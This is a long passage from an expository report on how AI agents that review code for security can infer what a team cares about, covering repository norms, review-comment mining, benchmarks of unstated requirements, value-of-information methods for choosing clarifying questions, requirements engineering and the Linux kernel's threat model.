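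People infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them, so they must be using assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Noisy rationality is a strong one. Other researchers have assumed specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and allowed for them when inferring preferences. An agent reading a repository could make the weaker assumptions that developers mostly mean what they write about their own choices, and that a choice requiring a sacrifice reflects their priorities better than something they left undone. Under the first assumption, a comment saying "known issue, no time before the release" points to a lack of staff rather than a lack of interest.

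Language models are trained on a great deal of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they probably learn many such assumptions. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out only learning them from the principal's behaviour alone. But because the assumptions come from people in general, they may be wrong about this principal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely accurate, so the practical concern is how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred preferences.

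### Reading a repository

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's norms before an agent starts work. RepoNorm extracts stated rules from documents and configuration, infers possible unstated rules from the code, and then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, it found that several functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. It proposed that all functions reducing a list to one value do the same, but `sum` and `join` do not, so it narrowed the rule to functions that pick out one element. It also found that `min` and `max` share code, so it did not count them as independent evidence.

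He et al. tested three coding models on 121 tasks. The models complied with contribution requirements, such as updating the changelog, 32% to 45% more often in relative terms when given RepoNorm's norms than when given no added guidance. For norms that the task description left out, the gain was 11% to 18%. In a sample of the norms RepoNorm produced, 86% were correct, so about one in seven of the rules an agent took from it would be wrong.

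Agents can also learn priorities from past review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggests that a project go through its review history and list the existing code that reviewers most often tell contributors to use. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at GA technologies, a Japanese company, that turns reviewers' comments into rules for an AI reviewer. To focus on points a model would miss on its own, the system keeps a comment only if a model shown the same code change without the comment fails to raise the point in up to three attempts. Of 974 comment threads with a recorded test, the model missed the point in 627 (64%). Filters had already removed comments that seemed trivial or too specific, so the share for all comments might be different.

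Turning a comment into a general rule can add things its author never said. Asada and colleagues traced 56 clauses from 12 of the rules back to the original discussions. Two were explicit in the discussions, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule kept the suggestion and added a reason about loops and external calls that grow with the number of items. Two months later, the AI reviewer cited the rule when it objected to an error notification inside a loop, which was advice the original reviewer had not given. The system recorded the AI reviewer's comment as fixed, which can mean either that the developer changed the code or that the tool repaired it automatically.

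Leaving the comments as they are isn't clearly better than extracting rules from them. *TOM-SWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent that builds a model of its user, concludes that retrieving past interactions is often not enough and that the agent must turn them into concrete constraints. In Asada's own comparison, a model caught 8 of 10 constructed problems when given the unedited discussion and 10 of 10 when given the extracted rule, a difference too small to decide between them. An agent can keep the original comments with each rule to check whether the principal asked for what the rule requires.

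### Tests of unstated requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks in which the request left out an important requirement. In every task, the agent could have discovered that requirement by looking around the phone.

| Category | Tasks | Example of an unstated requirement | Passed by GPT-5.2-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Let emergency contacts through when silencing the phone | 51.4% |
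| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Keep files that have no backup when deleting old documents | 48.2% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Remove internal pricing comments before forwarding an email thread | 47.8% |
| Accessibility | 33 | Use larger text when setting up calls for someone with poor sight | 42.4% |

GPT-5.2-pro did best overall, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of tasks and, on average, 72.7% of the requirements in a task. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted on what they saw at first without looking for context.

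The benchmark kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so its pass rates do not show how often models fail on ordinary requests. The agents also could not ask questions, and newer models have since replaced all the leading models tested. The agents' failure to check the information available to them is the more useful result for an agent that reports findings, which may have access to the relevant security page and never open it.

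An agent therefore needs some way to decide when to look. AURA, a system by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), estimates the gap between what a person literally asks and what they probably need. For example, someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA scores this gap from 0 to 1 and allows more lookups before answering when the score is higher. On 100 such questions in a small simulated town, its answers scored 0.804 for covering the hidden need. An agent that looked things up as it reasoned scored 0.733, and one that answered only from the visible scene scored 0.223.

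The questions with the highest gap scores benefited least from the extra step (the correlation was −0.33), so the score can help an agent decide whether to look something up, but a higher score doesn't mean the agent will gain more. A simpler version that used the score only to limit lookups, and ignored AURA's suggestions about where to look, scored 0.827, which was better than the full system. AURA scored 0.09 lower than the ordinary agent on questions about a character's underlying goal, which come closest to inferring a principal's priorities. GPT-4o mini, an older model, both wrote and graded the answers. In a separate comparison, human raters found AURA's answers less factually accurate than the ordinary agent's.

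Neither benchmark involves choosing which findings to report. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as human reviewers about the same code. It turns 234 human comments on 184 pull requests (proposed code changes) into automated tests, each of which fails on the original code and passes once the comment is addressed. An AI tool reviews the change, a separate coding agent revises the code using only the tool's comments, and the tests show whether the revision resolved the human reviewer's concern.

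Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. All four together passed 41.5%. The human comments score 100% because the benchmark dropped any comment that the coding agent could not act on successfully. Codex passed more tests per comment than Claude Code. It made 324 comments and passed about 47 tests, or one for every 7 comments, while Claude Code made 1,336 and passed about 75, or one for every 18.

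The tools did better on robustness and functional correctness than on documentation and design. On maintainability, which includes consistency with a project's own practices, they passed between 7.9% and 27% of the tests. In one case, a human reviewer had asked a contributor to detect Google's Colab service the way the rest of the project did, although the contributor's code was not wrong in general.

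Zhang and his co-authors think the tools lack knowledge of such local conventions. That is plausible, especially as RepoNorm's norms helped agents that write code, but Zhang's team did not test it by giving the tools more context. Some of the gap also comes from how the tests judge fixes. In one case, Claude Code spotted the same problem as the human reviewer, a limit on the length of a text field, but failed the test because it suggested a higher limit where the reviewer wanted no limit. Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code rather than running it, so they may reject other reasonable fixes too.

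Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 77 (84%) useful, meaning that the comment identified a valid issue or suggested an improvement. This measure is closer to correctness than to relevance, because nobody asked the projects' maintainers whether they wanted those comments.

### Stale documents, habits and other people's code

A document can reflect priorities that the principal has since abandoned, as curl's past advisories did once the project raised its bar for a LOW rating. An agent should give an old document less weight rather than ignore it. In the file-sharing example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the security page is out of date, and that an outdated page would have a 25% chance of containing this text under either hypothesis. The page is then about 2.4 times as likely under H, rather than four times, and it raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.71 rather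 than 0.8. Change history can help an agent estimate the risk that a document is outdated. RepoNorm searches that history when the current files don't answer a specific question about a norm.

Habits are harder to allow for, because repetition looks like strong evidence. Suppose a team has merged 50 changes without checking for integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. An agent might treat each omission as a separate choice that is only 1.1 times as likely if the team doesn't care about overflow. Starting from even odds, the 50 omissions together would then give odds of 117 to 1 that the team doesn't care. But if nobody ever installed the tool that checks for overflow, all 50 omissions have the same cause and amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about noisy rationality, an assumption that can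 lead to wrong conclusions when people repeatedly make poor choices.

*Mind Modeling* (2026) recommends considering several explanations for a pattern and revising them with new evidence, rather than concluding that the person has one stable trait. An agent can then look for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. For example, if the team fixed an overflow within a day the one time a user reported it, they probably do care about overflows.

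Finally, the documents, code and past requests may reflect someone else's priorities. A repository often contains code copied from other projects, with their conventions, and the person asking for a review may not have written any of it. Models also bring conventions from their training. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found high rates of revision for style (23.4%) and refactoring (27.1%) in pull requests written with AI agents, and attributed them to training on many codebases with conflicting conventions. Even within one team, the developer who wrote the security page may have different priorities from the manager who has to approve the next release.

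An agent can limit this error by recording who produced each trace and by showing the principal what it has inferred. *ThreatForest* (2026), a system that drafts possible threats to a software project, first works out from the repository which services the project uses, how people log in and how sensitive the data is. It then shows a summary to a person, who can correct it. Someone who knows the project can spot a wrong entry in the summary much faster than they could work out that it had caused a dozen irrelevant findings.

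## Choosing which questions to ask the principal

If an agent is still unsure which findings matter after reading documents, code and past requests, it can ask the principal. But people have limited patience for questions, and many answers wouldn't change what the agent reports. *Preference elicitation* means learning what someone values by choosing questions and updating on the answers. Researchers have tried it mostly on medical choices, shopping, customer service and robots, so using it to choose findings is an extrapolation.

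### What a question is worth

An agent that elicits preferences repeats a short cycle:

1. It lists the possibilities for what the principal values and gives each a probability.
2. It lists some questions it could ask and the answers each might get.
3. For each question, it works out how much better its best action would be, on average, once it had the answer.
4. It subtracts what the question costs the principal and asks the one with the most value left.
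5. It updates the probabilities using the answer and starts again.

The agent stops when no question is worth its cost, and then acts on what it believes. The score is the value of information applied to a question, with U(a) again measuring how well action a turns out for the principal:

value of question = Σ P(answer) × maxₐ E(U(a) | answer) − maxₐ E(U(a))

The sum covers every possible answer.

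In this example, whose numbers are invented, an agent may report only one finding to a software team. There is a 60% chance that the team cares only about remote attackers and a 40% chance that it also cares about local ones. Finding A is a flaw in the network code. It matters less if the team also cares about local attackers, because in that case the team is about to replace that code. Finding B is a flaw that only a local user could exploit. The table shows how many hours each choice saves the team.

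| Choice | Only remote attackers matter (60%) | Local attackers matter too (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Report B | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Ask, then report the better one | 10 | 20 | 14 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should report B, which saves 8 hours on average. If it asks first, it saves 14 on average, so the question is worth up to 6 hours of the team's time. The team could probably answer it in a minute.

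The question is worth less if the agent can send both findings. Suppose the team spends 3 hours checking each one. Sending both without asking gains 8.8 hours on average and asking first gains 11, so the question is worth 2.2 hours.

### Information gain

Many systems score questions by *expected information gain* instead, which is the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty:

information gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

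H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

In the example, asking which attackers matter gains 0.97 bits. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the team wants its report as a web page or a PDF, and considers them equally likely. Asking about the format gains 1 bit, so an agent that maximised information gain would ask about that instead, even though the answer wouldn't help it choose which finding to report. Like the measures of surprise discussed earlier, information gain doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

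*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the value of a question equals its information gain when the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth and there is no penalty for asking. So information gain is the right score for an agent whose only aim is to know the principal's preferences, but an agent that has to choose findings needs to know only the preferences that affect the choice.

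*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) identified the same waste in robotics. A robot that chooses questions to maximise information gain tries to learn every parameter of a person's reward function, even though many parameter settings would lead to identical behaviour. The paper's method groups preferences that lead to the same behaviour and asks only which group the person's preferences belong to. It outperformed information gain in a synthetic environment, an assistive robot task and a language task.

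*CLAIM* (2026), a system that asks clarifying questions about search-style queries, does part of this. It has several language models answer the query, groups their answers by meaning, and picks the question that would most reduce the entropy across the groups. A question that left the answers unchanged would score zero. But the system treats trivial disagreements the same as important ones.

### From prenatal tests to language models

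*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the cycle to women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, so the right choice depends heavily on how a woman regards each outcome. Asking her about every outcome takes hours. Clinicians had often used one set of values for everybody instead, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

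The model had 108 outcomes. The system began with a probability distribution over a woman's values, based on interviews with other women. Each question asked her to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a stated probability of getting the best. That probability could take any value, but Chajewska and her co-authors proved, for a simple version of the model, that the most valuable question always uses a probability at which two plans are equally good. This left the system with few questions to compare. It stopped asking when the expected loss from following its current recommendation fell below a threshold.

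In a test on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, the system needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. With a stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0. It usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than stop too early. A few questions were enough because most of a woman's preferences didn't affect which test she should have. The same is probably true of a software team, since an agent can choose well between two findings while knowing very little about the team.

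This method needs a sensible starting distribution, which an agent may lack if it has no record of similar principals. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose questions without such a distribution, aiming to reduce the largest loss the decision could cause compared with the best choice. In the example, reporting A could lose the team 18 hours and reporting B could lose it 10, so an agent using this criterion would report B if it couldn't ask. An accurate answer about attackers would cut the largest possible loss from 10 hours to zero.

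Chajewska's system also judged each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a user likes two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or one of six gambles, each of which gives one of two neighbouring outcomes. The gamble on the right pair is worth about 0.95. But after a single question, even the most helpful answer leaves the best gamble worth only about 0.73, which is less than the safe option. Every question therefore scores zero, and the system takes the safe option without asking anything. Two or three questions would identify the pair, and they would be well worth asking even after subtracting 0.02 for each.

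Boutilier solves this by planning whole sequences of questions, which takes far more computation. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices, provides some evidence that planning ahead is often unnecessary. On synthetic data, choosing one question at a time achieved 94% of the information gain of planning three ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. But this comparison used information gain, which avoids the problem Boutilier describes because an answer can narrow the possibilities without yet changing the decision. In his example, asking whether the user likes one particular outcome gains about 0.92 bits. If an agent finds no single question worth asking, it could therefore use information gain to look for a useful sequence, as long as it counts only uncertainties that could affect its report.

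These earlier systems chose from questions of a fixed form, but language models can write new questions for each person. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 to question people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a program should accept. The model then predicted their judgments on new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples instead of answering questions.

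When the researchers took account of how quickly the predictions improved, asking people questions worked better than having them write descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. However, GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how useful they would be, and the method did not weigh the benefit of another question against the person's time.

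*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brings back the calculation of a question's value. A language model assigns a probability to each possibility, predicts the answers to a set of candidate questions, and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. The system then applies the value formula to each question and subtracts a fixed penalty.

One test of the system was a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the system kept asking about a diagnosis for several rounds after a rival method had reached its set confidence level and stopped. The extra questions were worthwhile because a correct diagnosis earned so much more.

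### Answers that mislead

All these calculations depend on the principal's answers, which can be wrong. Suppose the team in the two-finding example gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the agent allows for this. The average saving after asking falls from 14 hours to 14 − 13.2e hours. With a 10% error rate, the question is worth 4.7 hours instead of 6, and at about 45% it is worth nothing.

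Chajewska and colleagues note that different interview techniques produce very different answers from the same person, and that even the order of the gambles offered affects the results. This suggests that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. If so, asking more questions won't necessarily bring the agent closer to a fixed truth, because some of what it learns is a product of the interview.

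Choosing easier questions reduces the problem. People make the most errors when they find two options equally attractive, and in the prenatal study the most valuable questions were usually well away from that point. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports robot experiments in which people made fewer errors on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by an older method, which tried to rule out as many candidate preferences as possible. Information gain gives a low score to a question that people would answer almost at random, since the answer would reveal little.

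*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) found that letting people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers and improved learning. In simulations of three of the four robot tasks, the answer "about equal" was itself informative. An agent asking about findings could likewise accept "no strong view" instead of making a team choose between two kinds of bug that matter equally to it.

Asking about examples may work better than asking for general rules. In the study by Li and colleagues, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, showing people examples was the only form of questioning that clearly improved GPT-4's predictions. So instead of asking whether local attacks are in scope, a security agent might do better to describe a specific flaw and ask whether the team would want to hear about it.

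A question's wording can also lead people to a particular answer. Suppose the agent asks, "You want to hear about local attacks too, don't you?" and half of the teams that care only about remote attackers say yes to be safe. The question is then worth 3 hours instead of 6, and a yes should raise the agent's probability that the team cares about local attackers only from 40% to 57%. An agent that took the yes at face value might send the team local findings it doesn't want.

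Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of participants whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of participants who had written descriptions, to see whether the questioning had influenced them. They found no overall difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the conversations were short, GPT-4 was not trying to lead anyone, and a comparison between groups would miss individual changes that cancelled out.

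### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

A good method for choosing questions helps only if the agent asks them before starting work. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues at Stanford (2026) rewrote well-specified tasks as vague requests. For example, a request for a particular toy excavator became "I need something to keep him busy". Another language model played the user and answered the assistant's questions. Once the assistant was ready to start, it ranked 15 candidate tasks. On the vaguest requests, 14 models ranked the right task first an average of 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, compared with about 7% for guessing.

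People scored 48% on an easier version of the shopping task, in which the user made more concrete requests. On the same five products, the median model scored about 25% and the best one 37%. Only 50 people took part, so their 11-point lead over the best model could be due to chance, though their lead over the median model is less likely to be.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the conversations that people had held with the simulated user. The models' median score roughly doubled to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 did better than the people had. So the models could work out what the user wanted when someone else had asked good questions, but their own questions didn't get enough information from the user.

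GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took six to nine turns but identified only 16% of the vague shopping requests, so asking more questions was not enough. Training that model to rank the right task highly in few turns raised its success rate from 15% to 24% on a separate set and cut how often it was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%. The models ran with little or no reasoning in these tests, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

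*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Background documents made their answers more accurate, but even with them the best models answered only about 60% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with more than 70% of unambiguous ones. The paper suggests that the models lacked information about the user's intent rather than background knowledge.

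In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models would ask about hidden goals unprompted. They gave open models planning puzzles that included only the goals a person had stated, which were not all of them, and the plan that person expected a robot to follow. None of the models asked anything. However, the prompts told them to name the goals in a single reply, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a conversation.

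When the researchers told the models to ask questions, Gemma found the complete set of goals in 42% of block-stacking puzzles, up from 13%, but Qwen's success rate on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. After asking, models more often added goals that the person didn't have. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave incorrect answers, which may explain part of the decline. It also often listed the goals outright, so some of the improvement may come from copying rather than from good questions.

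Training can make questions more selective. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used tau-Bench, a test in which agents handle retail and airline requests with software tools. They trained a small model to watch an agent work and to ask the user a question when it was needed. Its reward was the increase in the probability it gave to the user's true goal after hearing the answer:

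reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

Both terms are averages over the words or word fragments in the goal's description, so long goals don't count for more. Staying silent earns zero. The simulated user had to be strict, because if it had revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask good questions.

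With the trained model asking 1.2 questions per task, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. When a larger model without this training asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. One of the agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model's help and 18% when it received the user's full instructions at the start. Since it still failed 82% of tasks with full instructions, most of its failures came from carrying out the task, and questions about the user's goal could not fix them.

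Information gain works reasonably well in this setting because the goal is the task itself, so most of what the agent learns about the goal affects what it should do. But much of what an agent could learn about a team doesn't affect which findings it should choose. Computing the reward also requires knowing the true goal during training, and a team's real priorities are seldom available to train on.

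### The cost of interrupting

The penalty for asking a question is harder to set than the formula suggests. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, although a tenth interruption probably annoys people more than the first. On the guessing game, they compared their method with the best of several alternatives, whose settings they chose after seeing which worked best at each penalty level.

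| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking a question was 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method asked anyway and lost points. With accurate estimates it would have asked nothing, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions. An agent working for a busy team should therefore ask only when a question's estimated value is well above the burden it puts on the team.

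Too many questions can also make the agent's work worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions per task, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They think the extra conversation distracted the agent from the details that mattered.

Timing also affects how much effort a question takes or saves. If an agent waits until it has finished its search, it knows which findings each answer would affect, and it can ask one question that settles several of them. If it asks before a long search, the answer may save it from examining code that nobody cares about.

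An answer can also be useful more than once. If the team will face ten choices like the one between A and B, and its priorities stay the same, asking about local attackers once is worth up to 60 hours. But the agent has to record the answer where it can find it again, or it will interrupt the team again with the same question.

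## Writing requirements and threat models that an agent can apply

When an agent records a principal's answer for reuse, it has written a small requirement. *Requirements engineering* is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what people want from a system and stating it precisely enough to check. Engineers developed its methods to build software, not to choose findings, but security teams have begun to write requirements documents for agents to read.

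### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

People usually want something to be true of the world, and a program can bring about only part of it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment in which the program will work. A *specification* is a requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about that environment.

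*Domain assumptions* connect the two. They are statements about how the environment behaves whatever the program does. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained the relationship in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S. If the assumptions are true and the program meets its specification, the team gets what it wanted.

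The curl certificate bug described earlier can be written this way:

- **R:** A stranger on the network cannot impersonate the site that a user asked for.
- **S:** curl accepts a wildcard certificate only for names that match it under the standard.
- **D:** Certificate issuers give a site's certificate only to its owner. A name that begins with a dot reaches curl only if someone has edited the list of hosts on the user's own machine, which a stranger on the network cannot do.

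The bug violated the specification, S, because curl accepted `*.example.com` for `.example.com`. But the requirement, R, still held, because the error could help only someone who already had access to the machine. In the formula, S is enough to guarantee R but may not be necessary for it. A correct report that a program violates its specification therefore doesn't show that the requirement has failed. The agent also has to check whether R still follows from the assumptions and the program's actual behavior.

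The second and third findings in this table are invented for comparison.

| Finding | Specification | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| curl accepts `*.example.com` for `.example.com` | Broken | Still holds |
| curl accepts `*.example.com` for an unrelated bank's site | Broken | Fails |
| An issuer gives a site's certificate to an impostor | Met | Fails |

An agent that only compared the code with the specification would treat the first two findings alike and miss the third. To tell the findings apart, it needs to know what the team wants and what the team assumes about the outside world, and it can't reliably infer either from the code.

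### Turning wishes into checkable statements

An agent can't check code against a goal as broad as "keep customers' data safe". In *goal refinement*, the team asks how it will achieve such a goal and answers with smaller goals that together should be enough. It keeps dividing these until it can make one person or program responsible for each.

Suppose a file-sharing company starts with the goal that only people a customer has invited can read that customer's files. One smaller goal, a specification for the program, is that the server checks every download against the list of invitations. Another, a domain assumption about the staff, is that those with access to the disks don't copy files from them. If an agent then finds a way for staff to copy files, it can see that the team knew this was possible and chose to trust the staff.

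An agent can also follow the links between goals from a rule back to its purpose. If the server skips the check when someone downloads the company's logo, it breaks the rule about downloads, but the agent can see that no customer's file is at risk.

*Misuse cases* do a similar job for attacks. An ordinary use case describes, step by step, how someone gets what they want from a system. Around 2000, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed that teams also describe how an attacker could do something the owner wants to prevent. For example, a former employee might keep an old download link and use it to read new files. From a misuse case, an agent can learn who the attacker is, what access they start with and what counts as harm. A team can also write down the misuse cases it has decided to accept, such as an administrator deleting everything, so that the agent doesn't report them as discoveries.

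Rules for a single project can be more exact. In *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, Copes advises developers against vague prompts such as "find security bugs" and prefers rules like "every purchase webhook must verify its Paddle signature before causing side effects". A webhook is an automatic message from one service to another, in this case from the payment company Paddle. An agent can check the code that handles each one. But the rule specifies only what the code must do, so an agent could find a true violation that doesn't matter, perhaps in a demo that never handles money. The team should record the rule's purpose next to it.

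### What interviews miss

Most requirements come from conversations with *stakeholders*, the people who will use, pay for or be affected by a system. Much of their knowledge is *tacit*, which means they use it without putting it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Modern Analyst's *Revealing Invisible Requirements* distinguishes assumed requirements, which people expect without mentioning, from implied ones, which another requirement makes necessary. For example, a security team might not say that it doesn't want reports about test code, because it can't imagine anyone sending them.

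Interviewers and analysts lose information too. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) notes that interviewers may not know the field and have to think of good questions while following a lot of speech. Afterwards, according to *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025), analysts may overlook requirements in the transcript or add their own. The paper uses a language model to check whether each requirement follows from the transcript, which can expose both kinds of error.

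Language models can also look for needs that stakeholders only hint at. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes LENS, a system that reads interview transcripts and links each requirement it proposes to the passage that supports it. For stated requirements, LENS scored 84.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong requirements. It also inferred unstated requirements, though it can't recover a need that left no trace in the conversation. Experts in the field thought that 75% of the inferred requirements could usefully automate work or save time. If an agent treated every inference as an instruction, the other quarter would be a considerable burden.

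The limited evidence so far suggests that models interview about as well as people. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, to write follow-up questions. Its questions were better than human-written ones when the researchers gave it a list of common interviewing mistakes as guidance. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that ran whole interviews. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many errors as human interviewers and drew out a large portion of the requirements. But simulated stakeholders may be easier to interview than real ones, because someone has usually worked out their needs in advance.

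A model can also help people correct its understanding during the conversation. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) proposes that the model draft *user stories* and the stakeholder check them immediately. A user story names a person, what they want and why. An agent might write, "As the release manager, I want to hear about any flaw that a stranger can exploit over the network, so that I can decide whether to delay the release." The manager may notice that the story leaves out flaws that corrupt customers' files, which they might not have thought to mention otherwise.

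### The Linux kernel's threat model

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the hardware and isolates users and programs from one another. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, described the project's private security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that he blamed researchers who ran the same AI tools on the same code and reported the same bugs.

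Misclassified reports were a problem, as well as duplicates. *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that most bugs sent to the security team are regular bugs, which people misclassify because they don't know the kernel's threat model. Until that spring, no single project document set out the threat model.

In *Documentation*, a discussion on the Linux kernel's mailing list, Tarreau (2026) began in late April with one dense paragraph of exclusions. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suggested a list and later a separate file, partly to keep scanning tools from inventing situations that the project doesn't care about. Tarreau worried that people wouldn't read a second file, but Kroah-Hartman replied that AI tools are good at following links. On 1 May Tarreau posted a full draft written in three hours, and the project accepted a revised version on 12 May. *Merge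 tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*, the note released with it, explains that the maintainers hurried it out in the hope that some bug reporters would read it.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, begins with what the kernel guarantees. Users without special privileges can keep their files, memory, running programs and communications private from one another. Without the relevant *capabilities* (specific administrative powers), a user can't change the kernel's configuration, intercept other people's network traffic or crash the machine. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a security breach, while one that helps an attacker only after some other breach is just a weakness.

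The maintainers then list classes of problem that they don't consider vulnerabilities:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A flaw that appears only when a debugging feature is on |
| Excess of initial privileges | The root user, who has full control, crashes the kernel |
| Out of production use | An attack that works only in a laboratory with no other activity |
| Hardening failures | A way around an extra protection, with no way to exploit it |
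| Random information leaks | A few stray bytes of memory that the attacker can't choose |
| Non-conforming devices and media | A fake USB device that pretends to be another one |
| Physical access | An attack that requires opening up the machine |
| Functional and performance regressions | A problem that proper permissions and limits would prevent |

Many of these exclusions rest on domain assumptions, for example that administrators keep their systems up to date and that hardware follows its specification. Most of the exclusions are also concrete enough for an agent to compare with the conditions that trigger a bug.

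### One finding, step by step

Suppose an agent builds a corrupted *file system image*, a file with the contents and layout of a disk, and finds that the kernel crashes when someone mounts it (connects it so that the system can read the files inside). The agent can work through the document as follows:

1. It reproduces the crash on a version of the kernel that the project still maintains. If only an outdated version crashed, the finding would be out of scope.
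2. It compares the effect with the guarantees. A crash makes the machine unavailable, which users without elevated capabilities should not be able to do, so at this point the bug looks like a vulnerability.
3. It asks what an attacker needs before starting. Mounting a disk is a privileged operation, so anyone who can do it already has more power than the guarantee is meant to restrain. The kernel lets ordinary users create a *user namespace*, an enclosed area in which they hold every capability, but they can't mount disks from there either.
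4. It looks for exceptions. The bug could still be a vulnerability if the documentation for that file system's driver described it as hardened against hostile input. Suppose it doesn't.
5. It classifies the crash as a regular bug and sends it through the normal channels, ideally with a tested fix.

The crash is still real, and the maintainers still want to know about it. When Kroah-Hartman said that groups who worry about hostile USB devices should send patches, Tarreau answered that the project wanted the reports in any case, but not on the security list. An exclusion therefore mainly changes where a finding goes and how urgent it is. *Security bugs* does say that reporters needn't send unimportant bugs at all if they are in files that have a single maintainer and that nobody has changed for more than a year, since such code probably has almost no users left.

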